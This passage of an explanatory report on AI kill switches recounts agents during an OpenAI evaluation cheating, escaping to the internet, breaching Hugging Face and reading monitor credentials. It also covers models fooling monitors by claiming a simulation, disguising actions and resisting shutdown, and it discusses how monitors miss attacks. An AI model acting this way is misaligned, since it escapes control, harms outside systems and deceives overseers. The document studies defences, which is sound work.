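In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and agents that got stuck on the unsolved tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

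OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

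The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | One OpenAI team saw an agent doing this, but the people who led the response in July did not know |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
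| 4–5 July | Overloaded a software server until it crashed | Another alert. Responders found that agents had taken over the server and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
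| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research network | An alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders had found the message board and knew that agents were using the server to move through the network. A better sensor would not have helped, because the people who received the warning decided to let the test run.

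The attack on Hugging Face did not set off any of OpenAI's alarms. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Separate activity inside OpenAI's own network set off the alert two days later. By then the attack was over, though nobody had stopped it. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

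On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. At 14:43, during the investigation, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### An hour to respond

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to kinds of work it had not been monitoring. The monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training while it extended the monitoring.

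OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a possible problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity. If OpenAI had met both time limits on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the paged staff do not respond.

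The important change is that staff now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so the test can still continue if the monitor rates the danger too low. An hour is also slow, because the 10-gigabit line in the earlier example could carry 4.5 terabytes in that time, enough for four copies of a one-terabyte model.

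OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used its investigation to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so detecting this incident is weak evidence that they would detect the next one. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because OpenAI's remedies were outside the scope of their work. The page would also have been only a warning, like the one on 27 June.

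Agents can also interfere with what a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. Even so, engineers who build monitors for agents have to allow for deliberate falsification, which is not a concern when they fit a gauge to measure gas pressure.

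### A kill switch as a safety function

A kill switch for AI, like a trip in a plant, works only if every part of it does. Its parts are detection, a decision and switching. Let *d* be the chance that nobody detects the danger in time, *h* the chance that the people or software responsible then fail to order the stop, and *s* the chance that the breaker fails to carry it out. The chance that the kill switch fails is:

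P = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)

If detection misses half of all dangerous events, *P* is at least one half, even if the people and breakers never fail, and adding more breakers would not lower it. Even SIL 1, the least demanding band for industrial safety functions, allows at most one failure in ten.

More realistically, suppose detection misses 13% of events, the decision fails 5% of the time and the breakers fail once in 1,000 demands. The kill switch then fails 17.4% of the time. Breakers ten times as reliable would lower this failure rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To reach SIL 1, the owner would have to cut missed detections to about 5%.

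### How often monitors catch an attack

Most published detection rates come from made-up attacks. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on transcripts containing the kind of harmful behaviour they want to find. The monitoring is "offline", meaning it reviews actions after the agent has carried them out, so it can prompt a later shutdown but cannot prevent the first harmful act.

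Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives detailed results for the monitors that watched its Claude Mythos Preview model inside the company. The last column below also assumes, as before, a 5% chance of a failed decision and breakers that fail once in 1,000 demands.

| Test of the monitor | Attacks caught | Kill switch would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attempting a secret harmful task, with their reasoning visible | 97% | 8% |
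| A harder set of attacks | 87% | 17% |
| The same attacks after about 150,000 words of harmless transcript | 63% | 40% |
| The best strategy found by a METR tester | about 0% | almost always |

The monitor's detection rates range from nearly perfect to uselessly low, depending on the attack. The average is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who has found the monitor's weak point, though an average is reasonable for faults whose timing nobody chooses, such as a corroding valve that sticks. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the worst weaknesses, partly because the model did not name them when asked to guess. That is somewhat reassuring, but only while the weaknesses stay secret.

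These rates also apply only to work that the monitor checks. In April, Anthropic's offline monitors did not cover reinforcement-learning training or most evaluations, although a separate system monitored training.

False alarms are the other difficulty. The monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If it checks a million pieces of work, ten of them dangerous, and catches 87% of those ten, it produces about 10,000 flags, of which nine are real. Anthropic used a second stage of software to discard 95% of the flags, and in a small trial that stage kept four of five planted attacks. At those rates, about 500 flags would remain, and seven of them (1.4%) would be real. In the earlier example of an agent that might do $100,000 of damage, a 1.4% chance that a flag is real would justify suspending the agent, but nothing broader.

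The filtering can miss real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on to a person, probably because Anthropic had designed it to detect more serious dangers.

### Incidents that nobody saw

Real incidents have gone unnoticed for much longer than an hour. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. To look for more, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no others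 as serious.

Anthropic has since tested newer monitors on these incidents. Those that watch an agent live and can block its actions caught the behaviour reliably. Offline monitors that read the agents' reasoning caught the other incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. This is a common-cause failure, because the same bad reasoning led to the attack and caused the monitors to miss it.

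The live monitor is closer to an industrial trip because it acts without waiting for a person to decide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, for the company's internal cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is still software interpreting other software, but it stops only one task, so a mistaken stop does little harm.

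### Signals that could trip a breaker

A simpler signal might miss more kinds of danger but be harder to argue with. The table compares four candidates.

| Signal | What it could catch | What it would miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A large job on chips that should be idle | Harmful work on chips already in use | Frequent if the limit is tight, because normal work varies |
| Outbound traffic | Escape from a sealed test, rapid theft of weights | Slow leaks, attacks that look like normal use | Rare in a sealed test, frequent at a site serving customers |
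| Loss of monitoring | Tampering with monitors, or work that nobody is watching | A monitor that is running but deceived | As frequent as crashes and maintenance |
| Missed human check-in | Staff who are locked out or absent | Staff who are deceived or see no danger | Depends on how often staff must check in |

Power draw is the easiest warning sign to measure and probably the least informative. An eight-accelerator server uses about 13 kilowatts, or 0.013% of the power of a 100-megawatt site, and it uses much the same amount whether the model's task is harmless or harmful. OpenAI's account of the July incident mentions no change in power draw.

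A limit on outbound network traffic is the closest equivalent to a pressure limit, provided that the permitted amount is zero. In all four Anthropic incidents, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake. A device that cut the cable at the first unauthorised connection could have stopped all four incidents without reading the models' reasoning. In OpenAI's case, the agents reached the internet through a server that was allowed to fetch software, so the device would also have needed a list of approved destinations. Their first outside connection, on 8 July, was to a public bug-tracking page, which would presumably not have been on the list. They first extracted data from Hugging Face more than three days later.

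A site that serves customers sends out data all day, so outgoing traffic alone does not indicate danger. A limit on its volume could catch someone copying the model's weights quickly, but a thief who spread a terabyte over 30 days would need only about 3 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one video stream. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's network might send even less.

Shutting down when monitoring is lost applies the same fail-safe principle used to tell a broken transmitter wire from low pressure. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement-learning training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. If software enforced this requirement as an interlock, work could not start without such a monitor, and the July tests, which had none running, would not have started. Using several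 independent monitors that vote on whether to shut down could keep the crash of one monitor from stopping the work.

A shutdown triggered by a missed check-in would not have helped in July, since the staff were present and saw no reason to stop. It can also stop the site needlessly. If somebody has to confirm every eight hours and forgets once in 1,000 times, the site shuts down by mistake about once a year. With hourly check-ins, this happens almost nine times a year, and each shutdown may cost millions of dollars.

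OpenAI is adding decoys as another kind of signal. A security team might plant a password that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The agents in July collected so many credentials that they could well have tried a decoy. An agent that suspected a trap might leave the password alone, but few legitimate programs would try it.

These signals justify different stops. An unauthorised connection from a sealed test is good grounds for cutting the cable automatically, but not for shutting down a whole site unless cutting the cable has failed and the traffic continues.

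### A test of the whole switch

Testing the complete function, as technicians do with the gas vessel's trip, could settle the disagreement. Testers would release a simulated rogue agent into real work without telling staff when, and give it a harmless task, such as copying a planted file to an outside server. The switch would pass if it disconnected the agent or shut down its computer before the copy finished. Between drills, the operator would count false trips.

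Published tests fall well short of this. Anthropic wrote in April that it had not tested its monitoring end to end with attacks designed to evade it. Its trial of the second stage used only five transcripts, and a score of four out of five is consistent with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

A switch would have to pass 29 drills without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails no more than once in ten demands. At one drill a week, that takes about seven months. The drills should vary, and the testers should be free to study the monitors, because Anthropic's results depended heavily on the choice of attack. People should direct some of the attacks, since a capable model may detect a drill and behave differently.

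SIL 2 would take 299 successful drills, or almost six years at the same pace. Developers replace their models far more often than every six years, and each new model may evade monitors that caught the last one. It is much easier to prove that a fixed rule such as "nothing leaves this test" works, because a machine can attempt a forbidden connection thousands of times a day and check that the cable goes dead each time.

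## Whether the stop can be kept separate from what it stops

A kill switch that passes every drill can still fail if the AI tampers with it before anyone uses it. If OpenAI had stored the password for a software kill switch with the credentials its agents read on 19 July, the agents would have had that password too. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a designer cannot assume that an AI will leave its off-switch alone.

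Plant engineers first separated protection systems from control systems so that one fault could not disable both. The separation now also has to keep out intruders, which is harder because an intruder looks for any remaining connection.

### How plants separate protection from control

The gas vessel's trip has its own transmitters, safety controller and shutdown valve. If a stuck gauge causes the control system to let the pressure rise, the trip's separate transmitters can still detect the rise. They also give the trip true readings when somebody has falsified the readings in the control system. A separate controller keeps working if the control system crashes or receives a bad update, and a separate valve can close when the control valve has stuck open.

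Networks are harder to separate because people want the data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that safety systems were historically air-gapped from the control system, meaning no network connected them. Some newer products exchange data with the control system or combine safety and control in one system. Operators can then see the state of the trip on their ordinary screens, but an intruder in the control system may also be able to reach the trip.

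*Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), part of the IEC 62443 standards, requires a plant's designers to divide its systems into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, and set a target security level for each. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. On the gas plant, the office computers, the control system and the trip might be three zones. The conduit between the trip and the control system would carry only pressure readings and valve positions, and none would connect the trip to the office computers.

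Dividing a plant's network into zones keeps an intruder who gets into one part from reaching the rest. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in six other countries, gives the example of a plant with no zones, where a contractor who logs in to service one machine can reach every other device on the network.

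A firewall usually guards a conduit by filtering traffic according to rules, and a mistake in the rules can leave the conduit open. A data diode, or one-way gateway, is harder to get wrong because it typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, with nothing to send a signal back. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from a safety system. The trip can then report its state, but no command can come back along the same link.

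The NCSC warns that a diode controls only the direction of the data. A diode pointing into a protected zone lets in malicious files as easily as harmless ones. Some designers install two diodes in opposite directions and join them with software, which recreates the two-way connection they were trying to avoid.

Engineers sometimes need to change the safety controller's program, for instance to correct a trip limit. Many controllers have a physical key and accept a new program when the key is at "Program", but should refuse one when it is at "Run". NIST advises leaving the key at "Run" except during programming. This prevents somebody with stolen passwords from changing the trip limit from another country, because someone has to turn the key at the cabinet first. The FBI adds that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the key is at "Program".

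An air gap blocks all remote access over a network, but somebody still has to bring in updates on a laptop or a removable drive. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed air gaps in this way. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that it spread indiscriminately, including on removable drives, but carried out its full attack only where it found the equipment it was built for. The worm reportedly damaged Iran's nuclear programme by changing the code in the controllers of its centrifuges. Plants with an air gap therefore need rules for everything people carry across it. The FBI advises scanning every drive and disc, and never connecting the computers that program safety controllers to any other network.

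### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware now known as Triton. The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute but does not name the plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia.

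By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. From there they moved to the operations network, and then to a computer used to program the safety controllers. Proper zones would have put those controllers out of reach. Jeffries and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, conclude that the plant had not properly separated its safety network. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company Dragos also found the safety system connected to the operations network, against recommended practice.

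The last barrier was the key on each controller. According to the energy news service E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers whose key had been left at "Program", and they compromised at least six. The podcast Darknet Diaries suggests that technicians left the key there to avoid repeating the ten-minute walk from the control room for each change.

Turning the key back would not have removed the intruders. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes a US government analysis which found that the malware, once installed, worked in any key position. The controller's own software presumably enforced the key's setting, so anyone who changed that software could bypass the key. A key that physically disconnected the programming cable would not have had this weakness.

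The malware twice produced signs that could have exposed it. The first time, on 2 June, it accidentally shut down one controller, which stopped the refinery for a week. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The staff blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant, and the intruders went undetected for another two months. As at Salem, people had investigated a trip and missed the failure behind it.

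The second shutdown came at 7:43 in the evening on 4 August. The process was running normally, and the control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. The controllers run the same program on several processors and compare the processors with one another. Idaho National Laboratory reports that this check failed, so the controllers put the plant into its safe state. The FBI attributes the failure to bugs in the malware. The fail-safe design worked, but only because the intruders had made a mistake. A better-written version might have stayed in the controllers until the plant needed them to shut it down safely.

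The refinery was down for another ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which is hard to believe because E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or over $1 million an hour.

Disabling a trip does not cause an accident by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes American officials who pointed out that a process running correctly will keep running correctly, and that the danger comes from a simultaneous attack on the process. This was a real possibility at Petro Rabigh, because the investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the control system. Since the same intruders could reach both layers of protection, they were a common cause of failure for layers that were meant to be independent.

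Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use. Jeffries and colleagues recommend adding layers that nobody can reprogram, such as pressure relief valves and walls to contain a spill. They also note that a safety system can use relays instead of a computer for its logic, which makes a cyberattack less likely to succeed. Relays suit a simple trip, but a large plant that has to check readings against hundreds of limits usually needs a computer.

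### What shares a network in a data centre

A data centre already has several ways to switch its computers off remotely. Most rely on small computers connected to a network, and an AI that had taken over that network might reach them.

The most common separate path is out-of-band management, which lets operators switch servers on and off and configure them without using the servers' own software. Each server has a small extra computer, called a baseboard management controller, that works independently of the server's operating system, even when the server is shut down (CISA, 2023). The controller could serve as a kill switch because an AI could take over the operating system without gaining control of it. But the controller has its own software, network connection and password, and CISA warns that owners often neglect all three. America's National Security Agency (NSA) adds that an intruder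 could use these controllers to run a critical server remotely while bypassing ordinary security tools.

The table lists the equipment that could switch off an AI's computers or help somebody to do so.

| Equipment | Use in an emergency | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Server management controllers | Switch off single servers | Switch them on again or lock the operators out |
| Remotely switched power units in the racks | Cut the power to single sockets | Restore it |
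| Battery supply (UPS) controls | Switch off a group of racks | Block the command or cause an outage |
| Breaker controls | Open breakers from the control room | Close them again or show a false position |
| Building management | Keep the cooling running and the doors working | Keep staff away from the equipment |

Cisco's *Securing Data Center Gray Space* (2026) describes the network that connects the generators, batteries, switchgear, cooling and building management. Cisco warns that owners cannot see everything on this network, outside suppliers have access to it, and no single team is in charge of it. These weaknesses are plausible, though Cisco has a reason to stress them because it sells equipment to protect such networks. A companion sheet from Cisco (2026) recommends separating the power, cooling and building-management equipment from both the servers' network and the out-of-band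 network, and letting only approved alarms and measurements across.

CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* (2022) reports that intruders have got into backup power supplies, often by using unchanged factory passwords. Suppliers had added internet connections for monitoring and maintenance. Responsibility for the devices might lie with the IT department, the building's operators or an outside contractor. CISA told owners to take the controls off the internet immediately.

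A separate management network helps, and the separation can be physical or done in software. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) favours physical separation, in which the management network has its own cables, switches and servers, and every device has a dedicated port for it. This is the safer and more expensive option. The cheaper one sends management traffic along the same cables as everything else and relies on software to keep it apart. The NSA warns that owners who choose this often let both networks use the same login server. An intruder who captures that server can move from one network to the other.

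These rules were not written with AI in mind. NIST published an initial draft of guidance on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in July. One difference is that an AI may have a legitimate reason to be on the building's network. At Google, an AI already adjusts data centre cooling to save energy, and keeping every AI off that network would lose those savings.

An owner should still use out-of-band management to switch off individual servers, and a physically separate network makes that more reliable. But a hard stop needs a path that works even if an intruder controls every network on the site.

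### A separate stop path

This example design uses the 1,000-megawatt site from the discussion of cutting power. The site has 500 blocks of servers, with a pair of breakers below each block's backup supply. The figures are invented. The design still needs a way to get the shutdown order from a person to the breakers without a computer network.

Three buttons stand in different places, perhaps the control room, the gatehouse and a neighbouring building, and pressing any two stops the site. A current can take three routes, each through a different pair of buttons, and pressing a button blocks the two routes that pass through it. The third route stays open until somebody presses a second button. The two-button rule is built into the wiring, so there is no software to alter. A broken wire at one button counts as one press, so it lights a warning lamp but does not stop the site.

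**The relays.** Through intermediate relays, the button circuit supplies a current to a relay in each block. While the current flows, the block's breakers stay closed. When it stops, the relay does three things:

- It cuts the current to the coil that holds each breaker's latch, so the breaker springs open.
- It sends current from a local battery to a second coil, like the one that worked at Salem, in case the latch has stuck.
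- It disconnects the motor or coil that closes the breaker, so no command from the building's network can restore the power. Somebody has to reset the relay by hand.

The breakers can keep their network connection for everyday measurements, as long as the wires from the relay do not pass through the networked electronics.

Each block needs its own circuit. If each of the 500 circuits failed once every 50 years, the site would have ten failures a year, and each would stop one block, or 0.2% of the site. If a single loop of wire ran through all 500 relays instead, each of those ten failures would stop the whole site. Even with separate circuits, a training job that uses every block may have to go back to its last saved copy when one block stops. If it saves a copy every half hour, it would lose up to five hours of work a year, plus the time to restart.

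An owner who also wanted a detector to stop the site automatically could wire its contact in series with the buttons. The detector could then interrupt the current, but it could not keep the current flowing once two people had pressed their buttons. An AI that took control of the detector could stop it from triggering or cause a needless shutdown, but it could not prevent a manual shutdown.

**Status reports.** The operators need to know which breakers have opened. A small computer can collect the positions of the breakers and the current in each block, and send them to the control room through a data diode. NCSC suggests that a site may be able to keep such a link running while it cuts every other connection. The diode protects the breakers but not the screen that displays the reports. An AI that controlled the screen could show 500 open breakers when half of them were closed. The design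 therefore also includes a lamp for each hall beside the buttons, wired directly to the breakers, and a simple current meter on each hall's supply.

Staff have to be able to get through the doors to the shutdown buttons. In the door-lock system that NIST describes, a controller unlocks the door only after a server has approved the person's badge, and that server may be in the cloud. During Facebook's 2021 outage, the company's own building security delayed its engineers. The rooms with the buttons need a lock that opens with an ordinary key.

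Somebody could disable a relay during maintenance and forget to restore it, as happened with the switch at Buncefield. A trapped key, like the one on a factory machine's gate, prevents this by letting the relay's cabinet open only while the block's main switch is off. Nobody can then work on the stop while the servers it protects are running.

The owner should run live tests of the separation, besides opening the breakers block by block. Security testers would try to reach the relays from every network on the site and should find no connection. They would repeat this after any building work, because contractors add cables. Once a year, staff would switch off the building's networks and check that they could still get to the buttons and stop a block.

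Most of the parts are familiar, although few data centres are likely to have them all.

| Part | In ordinary facilities | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons wired to breakers | Many computer rooms have one, for a single room | One command for the whole site, needing two people |
| Normally energised relays | Standard in plants and on factory machines | Their use in server halls, where owners fear accidental shutdowns |
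| Breakers below the backup supply | Present, mainly to protect the wiring | A second breaker in series, a second coil and blocked reclosing |
| One-way status link | Available for plants and high-security networks | Its use to report on a data centre's emergency stop |
| Live tests | Common for generators and batteries | Regular power cuts to server blocks that normally never lose power |

The design has no password, no program and no network address, so the Triton intruders would have had nothing to log in to. Its 500 relays could still share a manufacturing fault. Using two makes of relay, one for each breaker in a pair, would reduce that risk.

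### Air-gapping the AI's own computers

An owner could also air-gap the AI itself. A model with no outside connection cannot break into a hospital's network or send its own weights to another site, so a stop that took an hour might still be fast enough.

But a model that serves customers has to receive their questions and send back answers, so an air gap is practical only for training, for dangerous tests and for work whose results staff can carry out by hand. Even a test may need something from outside. OpenAI's agents escaped through a server used to fetch software. The alternative is to copy in all the necessary software beforehand and do without anything newer.

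Staff time is a bigger obstacle to an air gap than the amount of data, because engineers could no longer fix a fault from home. Staff could bring in 100 terabytes of training data on five 20-terabyte drives, and the finished weights would fit on one. A training job that ran across several sites would need private lines between them, and the air gap would have to surround all the sites and the lines.

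A data diode could bring in the training data instead, and NCSC considers diodes useful for getting hard-to-inspect data into an isolated network. The diode would let data into the training site and keep the weights from getting out. It would point the opposite way from the diode on a plant's trip, which lets reports out and blocks incoming commands.

An air gap does not block what people carry across it. If a model writes a program and an engineer takes it out on a drive and runs it, any malicious code in the program gets out too.

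For a model that serves customers, a low-capacity connection is a partial substitute. A site that sends 100,000 answers at a time, each at 200 characters a second, needs about 20 megabytes a second, or 160 megabits. If the equipment at the end of the line were limited to that rate, copying out a terabyte of weights would take almost 14 hours, compared with about 13 minutes on the 10-gigabit line. The copying would also block all answers to customers, so somebody would surely notice. Like an alarm on outbound traffic, the limit would do little against a slow leak or an agent that is attacking other computers. It would also be too low for a service that produces images or video.

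### The people in the loop

An AI that wanted to keep running but could not reach the breakers would have to manipulate the people who press the buttons. It might send an operator a forged message saying that the emergency is a drill, or telephone in a convincing imitation of a manager's voice. Colgan and colleagues warn that it might also interfere with the computers that carry the shutdown order, so that the order never arrives.

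Requiring any two of three people to approve the stop protects against one who is absent, bribed or mistaken, and in the earlier example such a rule failed in only about one emergency out of 140. But the same false message can reach all three. If there is a 5% chance that a deception convinces all of them, the stop fails in about one emergency out of 18. As with two identical valves, adding a fourth person who relies on the same information would hardly help. Giving the three people different sources of information would help more. One might watch the current meters, another might watch the traffic leaving the site, and the third might work for a different organisation.

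NCSC recommends this kind of separation for plants. It says that no single person, role or system should have complete control of a critical function, and that systems for monitoring and analysis should not be able to give commands. An AI that summarises alarms has no direct control, but it may strongly influence operators who read nothing else. Operators should have at least one instrument whose reading does not pass through any AI, and they should not discuss the shutdown with the AI they are about to shut down.

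Intruders can intercept messages meant for the people responding to an attack, as they did during Petro Rabigh's recovery. The security team changed passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones. According to E&E News, the intruders already had access to the company's contact lists and could change the phone numbers, so they received some of the codes themselves. The FBI says they later returned to a file server to find out how the plant had responded to the attack.

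A data centre should therefore keep its emergency numbers and instructions on paper. An operator who receives an order by telephone would ring back on the printed number, preferably over a line outside the company's network. The same rule has to apply to an order not to press the button, since an AI would gain more by forging that one.

Maintenance requests need checking as well. Someone who could not reach the relays might still create a work order telling a technician to replace them with a plain length of wire. NCSC advises plants to verify that maintenance is legitimate, because attackers can use it as cover. The trapped key forces the technician to switch the block off first, but it cannot show whether the new part is the right one. A second technician, working from a paper drawing, would have to inspect and test the relay before the block went back into service.

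Operators can also be pressured not to stop a system, even when nobody deceives them. Stopping a large site may cost the company millions of dollars, and the staff at Yokkaichi telephoned for permission before switching off an AI that ran only a single column. ISO's rule for factory emergency stops is that the designer works out the consequences beforehand. Applying it here would mean agreeing on a short written list of conditions for stopping before any emergency, and promising not to punish anyone who follows the list and stops the system over a false alarm.

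Drills can also test the operators. In some, a tester would phone them, imitating a senior manager's voice, and tell them to leave the site running. The operators would pass if they called back on the printed number or pressed the shutdown buttons anyway.

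## Whether stopping known sites would stop every copy

Opening every breaker at a chemical plant would shut down the reactor, because the reactor is in one place. An AI model may also be running in other regions, on rented machines or in another country, where one site's breakers have no effect. Supporters of a hard stop answer that a leading model runs only on scarce, specialised chips, so the authorities could list the places able to run it. Sceptics think there are too many such places for a list to be complete.

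Many emergencies, such as one customer's agent following hidden instructions, require only a narrower stop. Stopping every copy matters when the fault is in the model itself or when an AI is copying itself to new machines.

### Where the copies are

A site shutdown works best against a training run on one campus. The run stops when its accelerators lose power, and no customers depend on the unfinished model. The last checkpoint survives, however. If the developer keeps a backup in another data centre, anybody with access to it and enough accelerators can resume the run or use the unfinished model as it is. The shutdown order therefore has to cover backups too. Training can also span several sites, as on Microsoft's network. Scher and Thiergart expect that 20 sites with 5,000 accelerators each could eventually do the work of one site with 100,000.

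Developers build commercial services to survive the loss of a site. Suppose a model runs in three equal regions, each at 60% capacity. If the authorities shut down one region, software sends its requests to the other two, which then run at 90%. An agent whose program runs on a customer's own computers gets its next answer from another region. After a second shutdown, the last region receives almost twice as many requests as it can handle and turns many away, but the model is still running.

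A-Team Insight accepts that an order to a data-centre operator could stop a model hosted in one place, but expects a service spread over several regions to degrade rather than stop. It cites no incident as evidence, and failover doesn't always work. It failed after a data-centre fire in South Korea, for example. But a shutdown shouldn't depend on failover being broken, so the developer has to disable it first or stop every region at once. If a service runs at 20 sites and each has an independent 95% chance of carrying out the order in time, all 20 will stop in time in only about 36% of emergencies.

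Another company may hold the weights under licence, as in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues. A shutdown order could reach those copies if the developer had a list of licensees and each licensee had reported where it runs the model, but there is no such list for stolen weights.

Weights that anybody can download are the hardest case. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model on the Hugging Face platform in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for starting a copy. The model is strong, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If one copy were attacking a hospital, cutting the power to the servers running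 it would stop only that copy. Taking down the download page would not delete copies already downloaded, and nobody knows where they all are.

### Eight chips to run a model, thousands to train it

A developer has to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, within a few months to train a leading model. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes about six calculations for every parameter (internal number) that the model uses at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an invented figure, the number of calculations would be:

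6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵

Eight accelerators, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would take about 74 years to finish. Finishing in 90 days would require about 2,400 of them.

Running the finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. K3.1 Pro is based on Kimi K3, a model of the same size whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD. Divided among eight accelerators, that is 195 gigabytes each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, says that eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X chips are enough, though the model barely fits. Nvidia's B200 has less memory, so running the model takes at least 16 of them.

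In this example, training takes about 300 times as many chips as running one copy. Real training runs can be much larger. Scher and Thiergart quote public estimates that Google used between 49,000 and 78,000 chips (12 to 19 groups of 4,096) to train Gemini Ultra. If they were today's accelerators, 49,000 chips could hold about 6,000 copies of Kimi K3.

A commercial service needs far more than the minimum of eight chips. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for efficiency, and a service with millions of users needs many such groups. An AI that has escaped its developer would not need this capacity, because it would have no customers to serve. A small installation need not be slow either. vLLM's developers ran Kimi K3 at 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

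This means a switch has to cover many more sites. Scher and Thiergart cite 2023 estimates of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and thousands or tens of thousands above 1 megawatt. Most had no AI accelerators, but a 1-megawatt site that had them could run about 70 copies, each using eight chips. A site just below the 50-megawatt threshold in the draft American grid rules could run more than 3,000 copies without having to register.

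The hardware requirement rules out most of the world's computers. 问舟 notes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running K3.1 Pro. But smaller models already run on laptops, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that these methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training job that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

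### How long the weights take to leave

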